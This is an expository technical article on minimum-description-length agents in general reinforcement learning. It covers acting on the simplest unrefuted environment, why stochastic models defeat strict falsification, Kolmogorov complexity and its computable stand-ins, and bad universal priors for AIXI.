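# Minimum-description-length agents: acting on the simplest environment not yet ruled out, and why noise breaks the method

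## Background: agents, environments and description length

A minimum-description-length agent (MDL agent) is a theoretical decision-maker that uses Occam's razor to choose how to act in an unknown world. It lists the possible worlds from simplest to most complex and acts as if the first one that its experience has not contradicted were the real one. When new experience contradicts that hypothesis, the agent moves down the list. This method works in part when nothing in the world is random, but it can fail completely when something is, because a hypothesis that gives every outcome some chance is never contradicted.

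MDL agents belong to the theory of universal agents, or general reinforcement learning. Researchers in this field ignore how much computation a learner needs and ask how it should behave if it assumes almost nothing about its surroundings. In ordinary reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, researchers usually assume that the program sees the full state of its world and can recover from any mistake. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, drops both assumptions. For example, a shopper in a supermarket cannot see what is missing from the fridge at home, and a robot that drives off a cliff cannot recover.

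### Acting in a known environment

Agent and environment take turns. At step $t$ the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$ between 0 and 1. The history $h_{<t} = a_1e_1\dots a_{t-1}e_{t-1}$ is the complete record of actions and percepts before step $t$. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing: it gives each action a probability $\pi(a_t \mid h_{<t})$, which may depend on anything in the history. An environment $\nu$ is the corresponding rule for percepts, with a probability $\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ for each percept that might follow the latest action. The letter $\mu$ stands for the true environment, the one the agent is actually in. Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, write the probability of a whole history as a product:

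$$\nu^{\pi}(h_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \pi(a_i \mid h_{<i})\;\nu(e_i \mid h_{<i}a_i)$$

Each step contributes the probability of the agent's action times the probability of the environment's response. The symbol $\nu(e_{1:t} \parallel a_{1:t})$ denotes the product of the environment's probabilities through step $t$. The double bar shows that actions are inputs to the environment, which assigns no probability to them.

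In a simple example, an agent moves along a corridor of five tiles, numbered 1 to 5. It starts on tile 1, always sees which tile it is on, and can step left, step right or stay. One tile holds an invisible dispenser, which gives a reward of 1 with probability $\theta$ at every step that ends there. All other tiles give 0. Each possible position of the dispenser is a different environment. The corridor is a smaller version of the gridworlds used for the experiments in *Universal Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Aslanides, Leike and Hutter, 2017).

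What should the agent maximise? Rewards may go on forever and their sum may be infinite, so the theory discounts later ones. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$ is

$$V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}) = \mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Big[(1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k r_{t+k}\;\Big|\;h_{<t}\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the ways the future could go. In words: the discounted reward that the policy would collect on average from now on, if $\nu$ were true. The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks rewards by the same proportion with each further step of delay, and the $1-\gamma$ in front keeps values between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, everything after the next 44 steps adds less than 0.01 to the value, so a nearly optimal plan need not look further ahead than that.

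The optimal value $V^*_\nu$ is the highest value that any policy achieves in $\nu$, and an optimal policy achieves it by choosing

$$\pi^*_\nu(h_{<t}) = \arg\max_{a}\sum_{e}\nu(e \mid h_{<t}a)\big[(1-\gamma)\,r + \gamma\,V^*_\nu(h_{<t}ae)\big]$$

where $r$ is the reward contained in the percept $e$. For each action, take every percept that might follow, count its reward plus the best value still attainable afterwards, and average by probability. Then pick the action with the highest result. Such a policy always exists if actions and percepts are finite in number and rewards have a bound, conditions that Leike assumes throughout.

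Suppose the agent knows that the dispenser is on tile 3. It walks two steps right and stays there. The first chance of a reward comes on the second step, so the value at the start is $\gamma\theta$, or 0.675 with $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\theta = 0.75$. Acting well in a known environment requires planning but no learning, however much computation the planning takes.

### Learning which environment is the true one

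An agent that does not know $\mu$ needs candidates. The model class $\mathcal{M}$ is the finite or countable set of environments that it considers, and the standard assumption is that $\mu$ is somewhere in it. A Bayesian agent also gives each candidate a prior weight $w(\nu)$, its degree of belief before any experience. The weights are positive and sum to 1. To predict the next percept, the agent averages the candidates' predictions by their current weights, which yields the Bayesian mixture $\xi$:

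$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) = \sum_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

When the percept arrives, Bayes' rule changes the weights:

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\frac{\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}{\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)}$$

A model gains weight if it gave the percept more probability than the mixture did, and loses weight if it gave it less.

In the corridor, suppose the agent knows $\theta$ but not the dispenser's position, and each of the five positions starts with weight 1/5. The agent steps onto tile 2 and receives nothing. If $\theta = 1$, the model with the dispenser on tile 2 assigned this percept probability 0, so its weight drops to 0 and the other four rise to 1/4 each. If $\theta = 0.75$, the same model assigned the empty percept probability 0.25, while the mixture assigned it 0.85. The model's weight falls from 0.20 to about 0.06, so the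 model is not ruled out.

The difference between those two cases is a general one. Applied over a whole history, Bayes' rule gives

$$w(\nu \mid h_{1:t}) = w(\nu)\;\frac{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}{\xi(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})}$$

The prior weight is positive. The denominator is also positive for any history that can occur, because the true environment is in the class and assigns that history positive probability. The posterior weight can therefore be 0 only if $\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})$ is 0. This is a product of finitely many factors, one per step, so it is 0 only if one of the factors is 0. A model's weight therefore becomes 0 only when a percept arrives to which the model assigned probability 0. A percept with small but positive probability under the model can lower the weight but cannot make it 0.

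In *AIXIJS*, the thesis behind a browser demonstration of these agents, Aslanides (2016) describes Bayesian learning as a generalisation of the philosopher Karl Popper's conjecture and refutation. Refutation is the extreme case, in which an environment's weight falls to 0. It is permanent because later percepts can only multiply the weight, which leaves it at 0. The prior weights must therefore all be positive, since an agent that starts with weight 0 on the true environment can never come to believe in it. Aslanides notes that this problem is informally called "Bayes Hell".

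The mixture $\xi$ takes a history and an action and returns probabilities for the next percept, so it is an environment, and the agent can plan in it with the same formula as in any other. The policy $\pi^*_\xi$ that is optimal in $\xi$ is the Bayes-optimal policy. Every model that still has weight affects this policy's choice of action in proportion to that weight.

### Uncertainty and noise

A percept can be unpredictable because the agent does not know which environment it is in, or because the environment itself is random. A deterministic environment gives every percept probability 0 or 1, while a stochastic one gives some percepts a probability in between. According to Leike, this randomness may come from the world, the agent's sensors, or errors in the model.

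Uncertainty and noise can produce the same probability at a single step. Take a corridor with $\theta = 1$ in which the agent gives each of the five possible dispenser positions weight 1/5. Nothing in this corridor is random, but the mixture gives a reward on tile 2 a probability of 1/5. The probability is also 1/5 in a corridor where $\theta = 1/5$ and the agent knows that the dispenser is on tile 2. After one visit to tile 2, the agent in the first corridor knows whether the dispenser is there, and the probability becomes 0 or 1. In the second corridor, it stays at 1/5 however many times the agent visits, because learning removes uncertainty but not noise.

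In the sum that defines $\xi$, the weights represent uncertainty about which model is correct, and each model's own probabilities represent noise. Aslanides and colleagues use this decomposition to explain a known failure of some agents that seek knowledge instead of reward. Such agents can be built to pursue percepts to which $\xi$ gives low probability. This works in deterministic environments, where only ignorance can make a percept improbable. But the same agent may watch the static on a detuned television forever, because each pattern is improbable even though the agent learns nothing from it.

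### Probabilities as code lengths

The "description length" in the agent's name comes from data compression. Suppose a sender encodes each possible message $x$ as a binary codeword, and no codeword is the beginning of another, so the receiver can tell where each one ends. The codeword lengths $L(x)$ then satisfy the Kraft inequality, $\sum_x 2^{-L(x)} \le 1$. Conversely, for any whole-number lengths that satisfy the inequality, there is such a code with those lengths.

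Given a distribution $P$, let each message $x$ have length $\log_2 (1/P(x))$, rounded up to a whole number of bits. Because probabilities sum to 1, these lengths satisfy the inequality, so a code with those lengths exists. A message of probability 1/8 gets 3 bits and one of probability 1/1024 gets 10, so a model that predicts the data well also compresses it well. Grünwald, in *A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle*, adds that if the data follow $P$, no other code is shorter on average.

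For an agent, the data are the percepts, with the actions as given. Their code length under a model $\nu$ is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})} = \sum_{i=1}^{t}\log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_i\mid h_{<i}a_i)}$$

so each step adds its own bits, few if the model expected the percept and many if it did not. A percept of probability 0 would need infinitely many. A refuted model is one that has no codeword for what happened.

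The minimum description length principle, which Aslanides and colleagues trace to the information theorist Jorma Rissanen in 1978, prefers the model that gives the shortest two-part code. *Minimum Encoding Approaches for Predictive Modeling* (2013) describes a two-part code as one that first states a hypothesis and then encodes the data with its help. If only the length of the encoded data counted, the principle would always favour the model that fits best, even one that merely has the data written into it.

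Suppose the agent stands on the dispenser for 20 steps and receives a reward on 15 of them. Encoding the 20 outcomes takes 20 bits under the model $\theta = 1/2$ and about 16.2 under $\theta = 3/4$. If writing down the first model takes 4 bits and the second 10, the totals are 24 and 26.2, so the cruder model gives the shorter description. After 200 steps with 150 rewards, the totals are 204 and about 172.3. The finer model now gives the shorter description, because its extra 6 bits are counted only once, while the bits it saves by predicting better grow with the data.

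In the theory, the 4 and the 10 come from Kolmogorov complexity. Given a universal machine $U$, a computer that can run any program, the Kolmogorov complexity $K(x)$ of a string $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that makes $U$ print $x$ and halt. A million zeros have a very short program, while a million coin flips almost certainly have no program much shorter than the flips themselves. Leike extends the definition to environments by numbering them in a fixed list that a machine can generate and taking $K(\nu)$ to be the complexity of $\nu$'s number in the list. No algorithm computes $K$, so any agent that runs in practice must order its models by something else.

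The best-known universal agent is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It is the Bayes-optimal policy for the class of all computable environments, with prior weights $w(\nu) = 2^{-K(\nu)}$. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, and the Kraft inequality ensures that the weights sum to at most 1. Hutter's *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) presents the design as a union of Epicurus's advice to keep every hypothesis consistent with the evidence and Ockham's preference for the simplest. AIXI is not computable either, and it serves as a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) uses it to mark the upper end of a scale of intelligence. This role is disputed, since Leike constructs priors that give every computable environment positive weight and still lock AIXI into a bad policy for as long as that policy earns some reward.

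Under AIXI's prior, the weight of a model after a history is proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\parallel a_{1:t})$. Taking logarithms shows that the model with the largest weight is the one with the shortest two-part description. AIXI chooses its actions using a weighted mixture of all the models, whereas an MDL agent chooses each action using a single model.

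## The rule: act on the simplest environment not yet ruled out

At every step, the strict MDL agent treats a single model as the truth. It takes all the models whose weight is still above 0, picks the least complex of them, and does what would be best if that model were correct. Aslanides states the rule as a pair of equations. With a subscript for the time step, they read

$$\rho_t = \arg\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}\,:\,w(\nu\mid h_{<t})>0} K(\nu), \qquad \pi_{\mathrm{MDL}}(h_{<t}) = \pi^*_{\rho_t}(h_{<t})$$

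where $\rho_t$ is the model in use at step $t$ and $\pi^*_{\rho_t}$ is its optimal policy.

Experience affects the choice of model only through the condition $w(\nu\mid h_{<t})>0$. A model is ruled out when a percept arrives to which it gave probability 0. This is called strict falsification, and a model that has not yet been falsified is consistent with the history. A model with weight 0.000001 is as eligible as one with weight 0.9, so the agent could cross models off a list instead of keeping weights. Two strict MDL agents with the same list and different positive priors always act alike.

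The agent always has a model to pick, since at least the true environment remains. Complexities are whole numbers of bits, so one of the remaining values is the smallest. Several models may share that value, so the agent needs a way to break ties. Aslanides's pseudocode therefore takes a complete ordering of the models as an input. With that ordering, the agent no longer needs the complexities themselves.

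### The loop

The agent repeats the following steps forever:

1. Find the first model in the ordering that is consistent with the history, and call it $\rho$.
2. Take the action that $\rho$'s optimal policy prescribes for the current history.
3. Receive the percept, add it to the history, and cross off every model that gave it probability 0.
4. If $\rho$ is still on the list, go back to step 2. If not, go back to step 1.

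The first step of the pseudocode in the thesis mistakenly takes the minimum over the whole class, including models that experience has already refuted. A program that followed it literally would select the same refuted model on every pass. The equation above avoids this by taking the minimum only over models with positive weight.

The agent can only move down the list, because every model above $\rho$ has already been refuted and refutation is permanent. It cannot move past the true environment, because nothing refutes it, but it may stop at a false model higher up.

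### A run in the corridor

In the corridor of five tiles, let $\nu_i$ be the model that places the dispenser on tile $i$. The class contains $\nu_1$ to $\nu_5$, and the agent tries them in that order, so a "simpler" model here is one whose dispenser is closer to the starting tile. The true dispenser is on tile 4 and always gives a reward ($\theta = 1$). All five models also have $\theta = 1$.

| Step | Model in use | Action | Tile reached | Reward | Models refuted |
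|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $\nu_1$ | stay | 1 | 0 | $\nu_1$ |
| 2 | $\nu_2$ | right | 2 | 0 | $\nu_2$ |
| 3 | $\nu_3$ | right | 3 | 0 | $\nu_3$ |
| 4 | $\nu_4$ | right | 4 | 1 | $\nu_5$ |
| 5 onwards | $\nu_4$ | stay | 4 | 1 | none |

If $\nu_1$ were true, the best plan would be to stay on tile 1 and collect a reward at every step. The agent tries this and receives no reward. Under $\nu_1$ that percept had probability 0, so the agent switches to $\nu_2$, whose optimal policy is to step right. Tiles 2 and 3 are empty too. On tile 4 the agent receives the reward that $\nu_4$ predicted, and it stays there from then on. The same reward rules out $\nu_5$, which the agent never used.

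This agent loses very little value by having to learn. An agent that knew where the dispenser was would walk straight to tile 4 and collect its first reward at step 3, for a value of $\gamma^2 = 0.81$ with $\gamma = 0.9$. The MDL agent spends its first step on tile 1, so it collects its first reward at step 4, for a value of $\gamma^3 \approx 0.73$.

The result changes if $\nu_5$ comes first and the others follow in numerical order. The agent sets out for tile 5 and reaches tile 4 at step 3, where it receives a reward, although $\nu_5$ predicts none there. That reward refutes every model except $\nu_4$, so the agent stays. It does as well as an agent that knew the true environment, even though it started from a false model. But if the dispenser is on tile 1, the agent walks away from it to the far end of the corridor, finds nothing there, and walks back. It receives its first reward at step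 8, for a value of $\gamma^7 \approx 0.48$, when staying put would have given a value of 1.

### Learning as a by-product

In the first run, the agent goes to tile 2 to collect a reward, and learns that the tile is empty only as a by-product. Its plan at each step is optimal for $\rho$ and treats $\rho$ as certain. If $\rho$ were true, there would be nothing to learn about which environment the agent was in, so information has no value in the plan. The agent therefore never chooses an action for what it might reveal, even though its path looks like a tile-by-tile search.

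The by-products are enough here because every false model in this class places a reward on a tile that has none, and its own optimal policy leads the agent to that tile unless some other percept refutes the model on the way. A model can also be wrong about places that its policy avoids. Its predictions along the agent's path may then all come true, so the agent keeps the model and never discovers the error.

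### Averaging over models

Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI plan using the mixture $\xi$, so every consistent model influences the next action. The MDL agent also keeps every consistent model, but it plans using only the simplest one.

The two kinds of agent sometimes behave identically in the corridor. If all five models start with weight 1/5 and the MDL agent tries them in numerical order, both agents check tile 1 first and then move right. The Bayes-optimal agent does so because it weighs the one-step delay from checking tile 1 against the long walk back it might face if it skipped that tile.

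Now let $\nu_5$ be the simplest model, with weight 0.24, and give the other four 0.19 each. The MDL agent immediately walks right. The Bayes-optimal agent still checks tile 1 first, because the best plan that begins by staying there has an expected value of about 0.81, against 0.78 for the best plan that begins by stepping right. In computing these values, the agent accounts for how each percept would change the mixture's predictions. Finding tile 1 empty, for example, would raise the weights of the other four models. The MDL agent's plan has no branch for the case in which $\nu_5$ is false.

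A Bayes-optimal agent can take a step to gain information if that information is worth more than the reward it gives up, whereas a strict MDL agent never does this. Planning in a mixture still does not guarantee that an agent explores enough, as Leike's examples of bad priors show.

### Choosing the shortest total code

The name "minimum description length" suggests a different rule, which is to choose the model with the shortest two-part code:

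$$\arg\min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}}\Big[K(\nu) + \log_2\frac{1}{\nu(e_{<t}\parallel a_{<t})}\Big]$$

The strict rule minimises only the first term, the model's complexity. It uses the second term, the code length of the data, as a pass-or-fail test in which any finite length passes.

The two rules agree if every model is deterministic. Such a model gives the percepts so far a probability of either 1 or 0, so encoding them takes either no bits or infinitely many. The simplest consistent model therefore has the shortest total description, and the strict rule picks the same model.

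When models are stochastic, the rules can select different ones. In the earlier example of an agent standing on a dispenser, the total code for $\theta = 3/4$ was about 32 bits shorter than the one for $\theta = 1/2$ after 200 steps. The strict rule would still select $\theta = 1/2$, because that model is simpler and gave every outcome a positive probability. Aslanides calls complexity a "strongly weighted regularizer" in this rule. A regulariser is a penalty that discourages a learner from choosing complicated models. Here the penalty is so strong that no improvement in fit justifies even one extra bit of complexity unless the simpler model has been ruled out.

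An agent that minimises total code length can also return to a model it had dropped if later data favour that model again. The penalised MDL agent works this way, with an adjustable weight on the code length of the data.

### Where the rule comes from

The method of going through a list of hypotheses and keeping the first one that fits is older than the theory of universal agents. E. Mark Gold named it identification by enumeration in his 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*, which studied how a learner could work out the grammar of an unknown language. Gold's learner receives one piece of information about the language at a time, and after each piece it guesses the first grammar on its list that is compatible with everything received so far. It succeeds if its guesses eventually settle on a correct grammar, even if it never knows they have settled.

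Gold found that success depends on the kind of information the learner gets. Suppose the candidates are the language of all strings of the letter *a* and, for each number $n$, the language of such strings with at most $n$ letters. Suppose also that the unlimited language is first on the list and the true limit is three letters. If the learner sees only examples of correct strings, it will see *a*, *aa* and *aaa* in some order, and it will keep its first guess forever because none of them contradicts it. If it is also told which strings are incorrect, it eventually learns that *aaaa* is incorrect and drops the unlimited language.

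Moving that language down the list does not solve the problem in general. Gold proved that if a class contains all the finite languages and at least one infinite one, no method can identify every language in the class from correct examples alone. The difficulty closely resembles the one noise creates for the MDL agent, because no observation can rule out a hypothesis that allows everything the learner could observe, even when the hypothesis is false.

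Gold's learner only listens, so its guesses don't affect the information it receives. A reinforcement learning agent acts on its current hypothesis, which therefore affects what it sees. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) applies enumeration to this setting with a policy that acts optimally for the first listed environment consistent with the history. The policy interrupts these actions with bursts of random ones, which Lattimore and Hutter needed to prove that its average shortfall from the best achievable value goes to zero.

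That policy differs from the strict MDL agent in more than its exploration. For simplicity, Lattimore and Hutter consider only deterministic environments. They call an environment consistent if it would have produced exactly the percepts in the history, so no environment gives the history a small but positive probability. Their list can also be in any order, though they suggest that the policy would probably be quite similar to AIXI if the list ran from simple to complex. The policy does not require computing complexities, but no algorithm can carry it out for the class they study, all deterministic computable environments, because finding the first consistent one is not computable.

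Later works are inconsistent about who invented the MDL agent. Aslanides's 2016 thesis and the 2017 survey by Aslanides and colleagues both cite Leike for "MDL agents" when listing variants of AIXI. Yet Leike's own thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, does not include an MDL agent in its chapter on acting. The agents it introduces there are the Bayes-optimal agent, knowledge-seeking agents, BayesExp (which combines the two), and Thompson sampling, which draws a model at random according to the current weights and acts on it for a while.

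Leike's thesis uses minimum description length as a method of prediction, in the version that minimises total code length. Leike shows that as an agent follows any fixed policy, the value that the selected model predicts for that policy converges to the true value. This result covers only the policy the agent is already following, so it does not show that an agent would do well by following the selected model's optimal policy.

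Aslanides's thesis and the survey both credit the algorithm itself to Lattimore and Hutter instead, but they print different algorithms. The thesis prints the strict loop, which keeps a model until that model assigns the history probability 0. The survey prints the penalised rule, which recalculates the best trade-off between complexity and fit at every step. However, the survey's text describes an agent that follows one environment "until it is falsified", which fits the strict loop better than the penalised rule.

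Neither algorithm is the 2011 policy, since both accept stochastic models and neither explores at random. Crediting Lattimore and Hutter is partly right, because the basic idea of acting on the first consistent environment comes from them. But Aslanides's thesis is the first of these works to present the strict rule as a separate agent, one that orders environments by complexity and does not explore. The 2011 optimality theorem does not apply to that agent, because the theorem's proof depends on random bursts of exploration.

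## What "simplest" means: Kolmogorov complexity and its stand-ins

The strict MDL agent needs its models ordered by complexity. In the theory, this means Kolmogorov complexity $K$, which no algorithm can compute. A practical agent therefore replaces $K$ with a computable quantity, called a complexity surrogate. The resulting order determines which false models the agent acts on before it reaches the true one, and sometimes whether it reaches the true one.

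### Why no program computes K

Bertrand Russell published a puzzle about the phrase "the smallest positive integer not definable in under sixty letters", and credited it to G. G. Berry, a librarian at Oxford. Only finitely many numbers have definitions that short, so there should be a smallest number without one. But the phrase has fifty-seven letters, so it would define that number in under sixty.

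Restating the puzzle in terms of programs proves that no program can compute $K(x)$ for every string $x$. Suppose one could. A search program could then use it to check all strings, from shortest to longest, and print the first one whose complexity is more than a million bits. Such a string exists because there are only finitely many programs of up to a million bits and each prints at most one string. The search program consists of the program for $K$, a few instructions, and the number one million, which has 20 binary digits. If it is 10,000 bits long, then 10,000 bits are enough to print a string that supposedly needs more than a million, which is a contradiction. If the program for $K$ is very long, a larger threshold $n$ gives the same contradiction, since writing $n$ down takes only about $\log_2 n$ bits.

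An agent needs only the order of its models by complexity, not their exact complexities, but that order is not computable either. There are $2^n$ strings of $n$ binary digits and only $2^n-1$ programs shorter than $n$ bits, so at least one string has complexity $n$ or more. If an algorithm could tell which of two strings is more complex, a short program could use it to find and print the most complex string of $n$ digits. For large $n$, that program would have fewer than $n$ bits, which contradicts the string's complexity of at least $n$. For a finite class of models, a table with the correct order exists, but no general method can find it.

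An algorithm can approach $K(x)$ from above by running all programs side by side, a few steps at a time, and recording the length of each one that prints $x$ and halts. The shortest length so far is an upper limit on $K(x)$, and it eventually falls to $K(x)$ because the shortest program for $x$ halts. But nobody can tell when that has happened, since a shorter program may still be running and no algorithm can decide in general whether a program will halt. No algorithm can approach $K(x)$ from below. If a procedure could certify "$K(x)$ is more than $n$" for arbitrarily large $n$, then for some large $n$ a program shorter than $n$ could print the first certified string, which is the same contradiction as before.

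An MDL agent could rank models by the current upper bounds on $K$ instead of $K$ itself. With finitely many models, the ranking would eventually become correct and stay correct, but the agent could never tell when that had happened. Until then, a tighter bound could reorder the models and make the agent switch, even though nothing had refuted the model in use.

### Changing the universal machine

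The value of $K$ depends on the universal machine that runs the programs. The invariance theorem limits how much. For any two universal machines $U$ and $U'$ there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(x) - K_{U'}(x)| \le c \quad \text{for every string } x$$

This holds because $U$ can run an interpreter for $U'$. Adding the interpreter to the front of any program for $U'$ gives a program for $U$ with the same output, longer only by the length of the interpreter, which does not depend on $x$. The same works in the other direction, and $c$ is the length of the longer interpreter.

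For long strings this is a strong guarantee. If $c$ is 10,000 bits, two machines can disagree about the complexity of a million coin flips by only about 1%. The guarantee extends to prediction. As Leike and Hutter (2015) explain in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, when a predictor uses Solomonoff's universal prior, the forerunner of AIXI's, the number of errors it makes on a computable, deterministic sequence is at most a constant multiple of the sequence's complexity. Changing the machine therefore changes this limit only by a constant.

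The theorem guarantees that two models keep their order on another machine only if their complexities differ by more than $2c$ bits. Below that gap, the order may reverse. In fact, for any finite set of models and any order, some universal machine produces that order. For example, to put the five corridor models in the order $\nu_4, \nu_2, \nu_5, \nu_1, \nu_3$, we can build a machine on which the program 0 prints the number of $\nu_4$, 10 prints that of $\nu_2$, 110 that of $\nu_5$, 1110 that of $\nu_1$ and 11110 that of $\nu_3$. If a program begins with 11111, the machine runs the rest of it exactly as $U$ would. The new machine is therefore universal, and any program for $U$ is only five bits longer on it. The five models now have complexities of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits, in the chosen order. The same construction works for $n$ models, with programs for $U$ becoming $n$ bits longer.

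### Bad universal priors

One might hope that an agent could recover from an unlucky machine, as a predictor does. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI may not. Their main construction is a "dogmatic" prior. Choose any computable policy $\pi$, however poor. Let $\nu_\pi$ be an environment that behaves exactly like AIXI's original mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$, and gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. Then form a new mixture

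$$\xi' = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\nu_\pi + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. This is still a universal mixture, in which every environment in the class has positive weight.

While the agent follows $\pi$, each percept has the same probability under $\nu_\pi$ as under $\xi$, so experience leaves their weights at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Deviating from $\pi$ earns nothing under $\nu_\pi$ and at most 1 under $\xi$, so its expected value is at most $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that is about 0.0099. AIXI therefore keeps following $\pi$ as long as it expects $\pi$ to earn more than 0.01.

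A dogmatic prior can make AIXI do worse than chance. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and $\pi$ gets only every third bit right. An AIXI with the dogmatic prior for $\pi$ earns 1/3 per step, while guessing at random would earn 1/2. A passive predictor would recover, because it sees the next bit whatever it predicted. AIXI would have to deviate from $\pi$ to discover that no punishment follows, but its prior makes punishment seem too likely to risk it. Aslanides built a small version of this problem in a gridworld. The agent believed that the neighbouring tiles were probably traps with a reward of −5 per step forever, whereas waiting in the corner gave −1. There were no traps, but the agent stayed in the corner for the whole simulation.

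Leike and Hutter also construct an "indifference" prior for an agent that cares only about its first $m$ steps. Every program on the corresponding machine begins with $m$ bits that scramble the agent's actions. All scrambles are equally likely, so no action changes what the agent expects, and every policy is optimal.

Leike and Hutter acknowledge that these machines are contrived, and point out that the indifference machine has no program of $m$ bits or fewer. But it is hard to define a natural machine. They discuss a 2010 attempt by Markus Müller, which looked for a stable distribution over machines based on how easily they simulate one another, but no such distribution exists. Another idea is to require a short interpreter between the chosen machine and a reference machine, but someone must still choose the reference machine. This requirement also does not exclude much. Leike and Hutter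 calculate that ordinary programs need only $\log_2(1/\varepsilon)$ extra bits on the dogmatic machine, rounded up, which is 7 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.01$.

The strict MDL agent is even easier to ruin than AIXI. One can build a machine on which the one-bit program 0 prints the number of $\nu_\pi$ and every ordinary program needs a 1 in front. All other complexities rise by one bit, and $\nu_\pi$ becomes the simplest environment. Under $\nu_\pi$, following $\pi$ always has positive value, because $\xi$ never rules out future reward, and deviating has zero value, so the agent follows $\pi$. Nothing it then sees can refute $\nu_\pi$, because $\xi$ gives positive probability to every history that can occur. The agent therefore follows $\pi$ forever, however little reward it earns. AIXI with the dogmatic prior can stop following $\pi$ once the reward it expects from doing so falls low enough.

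Exploration weakens the objection. Leike and Hutter note that BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to Bayes-optimal behaviour, approaches the optimal value on average over time whichever machine is used. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also recommends adding exploration to AIXI, with Thompson sampling as an example. However, BayesExp sometimes has to take actions that it expects to turn out very badly, and exploration doesn't help the strict MDL agent, which never explores on purpose.

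### Position in a list

The easiest surrogate to use is a model's index, its position $i$ in a list $\nu_1, \nu_2, \dots$ that some fixed program generates. The index gives an upper limit on complexity. To describe $\nu_i$, supply the number $i$ to the program that generates the list and take the $i$-th entry. Hence

$$K(\nu_i) \le K(i) + O(1)$$

where $O(1)$ stands for a constant that does not depend on $i$, here roughly the length of the generating program. Under Leike's definition, in which $K(\nu)$ is the complexity of the model's number, the two sides are equal and the constant is unnecessary.

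The number $i$ has about $\log_2 i$ binary digits, but a machine that reads it must also know where it ends. One solution is to state the number of digits first, writing each digit of that count twice and closing with 01. One million has 20 binary digits. The count 20 is 10100 in binary, so the description begins with 1100110000 and then 01. That takes 12 bits, and the whole description takes 32. In general,

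$$K(i) \le \log_2 i + 2\log_2\log_2 i + O(1)$$

because the count has about $\log_2\log_2 i$ digits and each appears twice.

A simpler formula appears in work by Hutter (2009), in *Discrete MDL Predicts in Total Variation*, which sets $K(\nu_i) = 2\log_2 i$. For the millionth model this gives about 40 bits. Each term $2^{-K(\nu_i)}$ is then $1/i^2$, and the sum over the whole list is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{\infty} 2^{-2\log_2 i} = \sum_{i=1}^{\infty}\frac{1}{i^2} = \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

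The Kraft inequality allows a sum of at most 1, so these are not quite the lengths of a real code. Adding one bit per model halves the sum to 0.82, which satisfies the inequality. Adding a fixed number of bits would not fix the formula $\log_2 i$, because the terms would be $1/i$ and their sum is infinite. Hutter's convergence theorem for MDL prediction also requires only that $K$ give a finite sum.

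These differences don't affect the strict agent, since $i$, $\log_2 i$ and $2\log_2 i$ all put the models in the same order. The exact formula matters only to an agent that weighs complexity against fit.

Ordering models by the index $i$ differs from ordering them by its complexity $K(i)$, because a low index always has low complexity, but a high index can have low complexity too. For example, 1,048,576 is $2^{20}$, so it has a very short description, while most numbers near it have no description much shorter than their own digits. An agent that ordered its models by $K(i)$ would try model 1,048,576 before most of its neighbours and before many models with much lower numbers, whereas an agent that orders by index tries it after 1,048,575 others. The contrast is greater for larger numbers. The description of $2^{1000}$ is barely longer than that of $2^{20}$, but fewer than one in a billion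 of the numbers between $2^{1000}$ and $2^{1001}$ have a program shorter than 970 bits, because there are too few programs that short.

Aslanides's thesis confuses a model's index with the Kolmogorov complexity of that index. It names the complexity, $K(i)$, as its surrogate for $K(\nu)$, but the agent chooses the lowest index first. This matters little in practice because the class has at most 100 models, and for numbers that small the differences in $K(i)$ are a few bits, which a change of machine can reverse. In the later survey by Aslanides and colleagues, the models' source code differs only in the position of the dispenser. The survey therefore rejects any surrogate for $K$ as a way to tell them apart and orders them row by row from the agent's starting corner.

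The same environment can also appear in a list many times, because many programs compute it. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* handles this by summing $2^{-K(i)}$ over all machines $i$ that compute the environment. An agent that goes by index uses only the earliest appearance, so the order in which it considers environments depends on how the list was generated.

### Program length, compression, trees and time

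Program length in a chosen language is the stand-in closest to the definition of $K$, and listing the language's programs from shortest to longest orders them by this measure. A model's length depends on what the language provides. For example, a gridworld takes a few lines in a language with a built-in grid and many more in a language without one. Choosing a language thus replaces choosing a universal machine, and leaves the same freedom to favour one model over another. A programmer may also miss a shorter way to write a model, so the length of a particular program is only an upper limit on the length of the shortest.

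A real compressor can shorten a model's description automatically. The compressed length plus the length of the decompressor is again an upper limit on $K$. But a compressor finds only the kinds of regularity it was designed to find, such as repeated phrases. A short program can generate the first million binary digits of $\pi$, yet an ordinary file compressor can hardly shorten them, so it would rate a model that uses those digits about as complex as one that uses a million coin flips. When descriptions are short, a compressor's fixed overhead can also be larger than the differences between models.

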